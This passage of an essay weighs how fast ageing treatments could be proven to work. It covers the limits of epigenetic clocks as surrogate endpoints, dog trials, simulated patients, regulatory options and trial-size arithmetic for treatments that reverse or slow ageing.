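Researchers would like trials to measure a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for the outcome and is available sooner, instead of counting deaths. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, machine-learning models that estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, usually from a blood sample. The first clocks predicted how many years a person had lived, while later ones predict the risk of death or the pace of physical decline. A trial that could rely on a clock might need only a few hundred people and a year or two.

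Epigenetic clocks can predict death. Kuo, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort*, followed 699 people in Tuscany for up to 24 years, 396 of whom died during that time. For most of the clocks, people whose clock advanced faster were more likely to die, even after the team adjusted for age and the clock's starting value. Without the adjustment for starting value, only two of the seven clocks showed this. The study didn't test a treatment, so illness could have both sped up the clocks and caused the deaths.

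Some clocks respond to treatment too. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) applied 16 clocks to 51 studies of drugs, diets, supplements and procedures. Clock readings fell overall in 19 of the studies and rose in five. Mediterranean diets and drugs that block TNF, an inflammatory signal, gave the most consistent results, while five studies of senolytics gave conflicting ones. According to the paper, nobody knows whether a short-term change in a clock leads to a longer or healthier life.

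Many results from a single clock are probably noise. In *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks*, Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) re-examined three studies in which one clock had shown people growing younger, and none of 11 other clocks confirmed it. Two tests of the same person can differ by 0.9 to 2.4 years on an older clock, and by 0.3 to 0.8 years on newer versions. The researchers advise trusting a change only if several clocks agree, including the more reliable versions and those trained on mortality or the pace of ageing.

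Even when several clocks agree, ageing might not have changed. In the same paper, the age estimates from several clocks jumped within a day of major surgery. Surgery can hardly cause years of ageing overnight, so the clocks must partly measure inflammation or the mix of cells in the blood. *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* cites a genetic study which found that no existing clock was especially rich in DNA sites that cause ageing. *A generator-matrix model quantifies the limited contribution of measured biomarkers* (Tanigawa and Iwaki, 2026) estimates that ordinary blood measurements don't account for about 90% of the rise in mortality with age.

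Surrogate measures have misled doctors before. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. A large trial found that the drugs killed some patients even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

The COSMOS trial was too small to show whether slowing the clocks reduces deaths. In a substudy of 958 people, the multivitamin modestly slowed two clocks (*Natural-Product-Derived Antioxidants and DNA Methylation-Based Epigenetic Aging*), but the whole trial showed no reduction in deaths (*Effects of cocoa extract supplementation on physical performance measures*). If the multivitamin had made people half a year younger, their risk of death would have fallen by about 4%, and detecting a fall that small takes about 17,000 deaths. The average drug in Sehgal's collection also moved the clocks by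 about half a year.

### Why validating a clock takes so long

Suppose a new drug sets an ageing clock back by five years. To learn whether it also sets the risk of death back by five years, researchers would have to compare deaths among treated and untreated people, in the long trial that the clock was supposed to replace. A superintelligence could design a better clock, but it would still need these results to know that the clock worked for this kind of drug. Once a clock had correctly predicted the effects of several drugs, researchers could reasonably use it for similar ones.

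Existing records could provide part of this evidence without further waiting. Some finished trials stored blood from before and after treatment, and their organisers know, or can find out, who later fell ill or died. A laboratory can read the marks in that blood now, and AI could test thousands of possible clocks against the outcomes in days. One such trial, DO-HEALTH, tested vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise in 2,157 older adults and found that the treatments reduced cancer and early frailty. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise*, a later analysis of stored samples, found that omega-3 also slowed several clocks. Large biobanks add many more people, but most of them were never in a trial, so their records cannot separate a treatment's effect from the effects of other habits among the people who chose it.

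Past trials also tested older treatments, most of which had small effects. They are a particularly poor guide to partial reprogramming, which acts on the same marks that the clocks measure. It could lower a clock's estimate of someone's age by decades without repairing the clogged arteries or stiff tissues that kill people.

### Dogs, simulated patients and faster approval

Pet dogs share our homes and get many of our diseases, but live much shorter lives. If a tenth of the older dogs in a trial died each year, 2,000 dogs would have as many deaths a year as 10,000 people with a yearly risk of 2%. Owners often decide when a sick dog dies, which adds noise, and a drug that works in dogs could still fail in people. Dog trials are therefore most useful for choosing which drugs to test in a large human trial.

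Simulated patients could replace some experiments or part of a trial. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reviews attempts to combine computer models with organ chips, small devices in which human cells imitate an organ. The combined models could help catch poisonous drugs and choose doses. Predicting an effect on lifespan is much harder, because it requires the same long-term data that the clocks lack.

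AI might also predict how many participants would have died without treatment, so that everyone could receive the drug. With a perfect prediction, a trial of 10,000 people could detect a 20% cut in deaths after about 160 deaths, which would take about a year. But volunteers tend to be healthier than other people, and if the prediction overestimated their risk by 25%, a useless drug would appear to cut deaths by 20%. A randomly chosen untreated group prevents this mistake, so it is hard to do without one when the expected effect is modest.

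Regulators could save time by accepting different evidence. If a trial counted the first major disease as well as death, and 6% of untreated people had one or the other each year, a trial of 10,000 people could detect a 20% cut in that rate in about 14 months. The FDA can already approve some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, and require more trials afterwards. Extending this to ageing would let people take a promising drug years earlier, but some people would take drugs that did not work.

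Regulators can also let companies merge phases. The ALS trial combines Phases II and III and takes about 3.1 years per drug, while separate trials typically take 6.7 years. Speeding up the final review would save less, since it takes only about a year and nearly every drug passes.

### When large effects show quickly

Amodei's best reply is that a treatment that could double lifespan would not need a trial designed to detect a 20% cut. The main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine produced a result in under four months because 162 people in the placebo group fell ill with Covid, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group.

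The reply works well for treatments that reverse ageing. Restoring men of 69 to the mortality of 49-year-olds would cut their risk of death by about 82%. A trial of only 1,000 men would probably detect the drop within a year or two, and doctors would notice changes in strength, eyesight and illness sooner.

It works much less well for treatments that slow ageing, because their benefit starts at zero and builds up. Suppose a drug halved the rate at which the risk of death rises with age. After one year, men who started at 69 would have a risk only 4% lower than untreated men, and the difference would take more than five years to reach 20%. A trial of 10,000 people would need about six and a half years to detect the effect, and much longer if they started at 50.

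Safety can take longer to establish than benefit. If none of 3,000 treated people suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, and a cancer caused by the treatment might not appear for years. An old person offered an 82% lower risk of death could sensibly accept this uncertainty, but a healthy 30-year-old, whose risk of death is already tiny, would have good reason to wait.

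If the first reprogramming treatment failed in people, its successor would need new trials. Even if each attempt took only three years from design to result, three in a row would take nine of Amodei's ten years.
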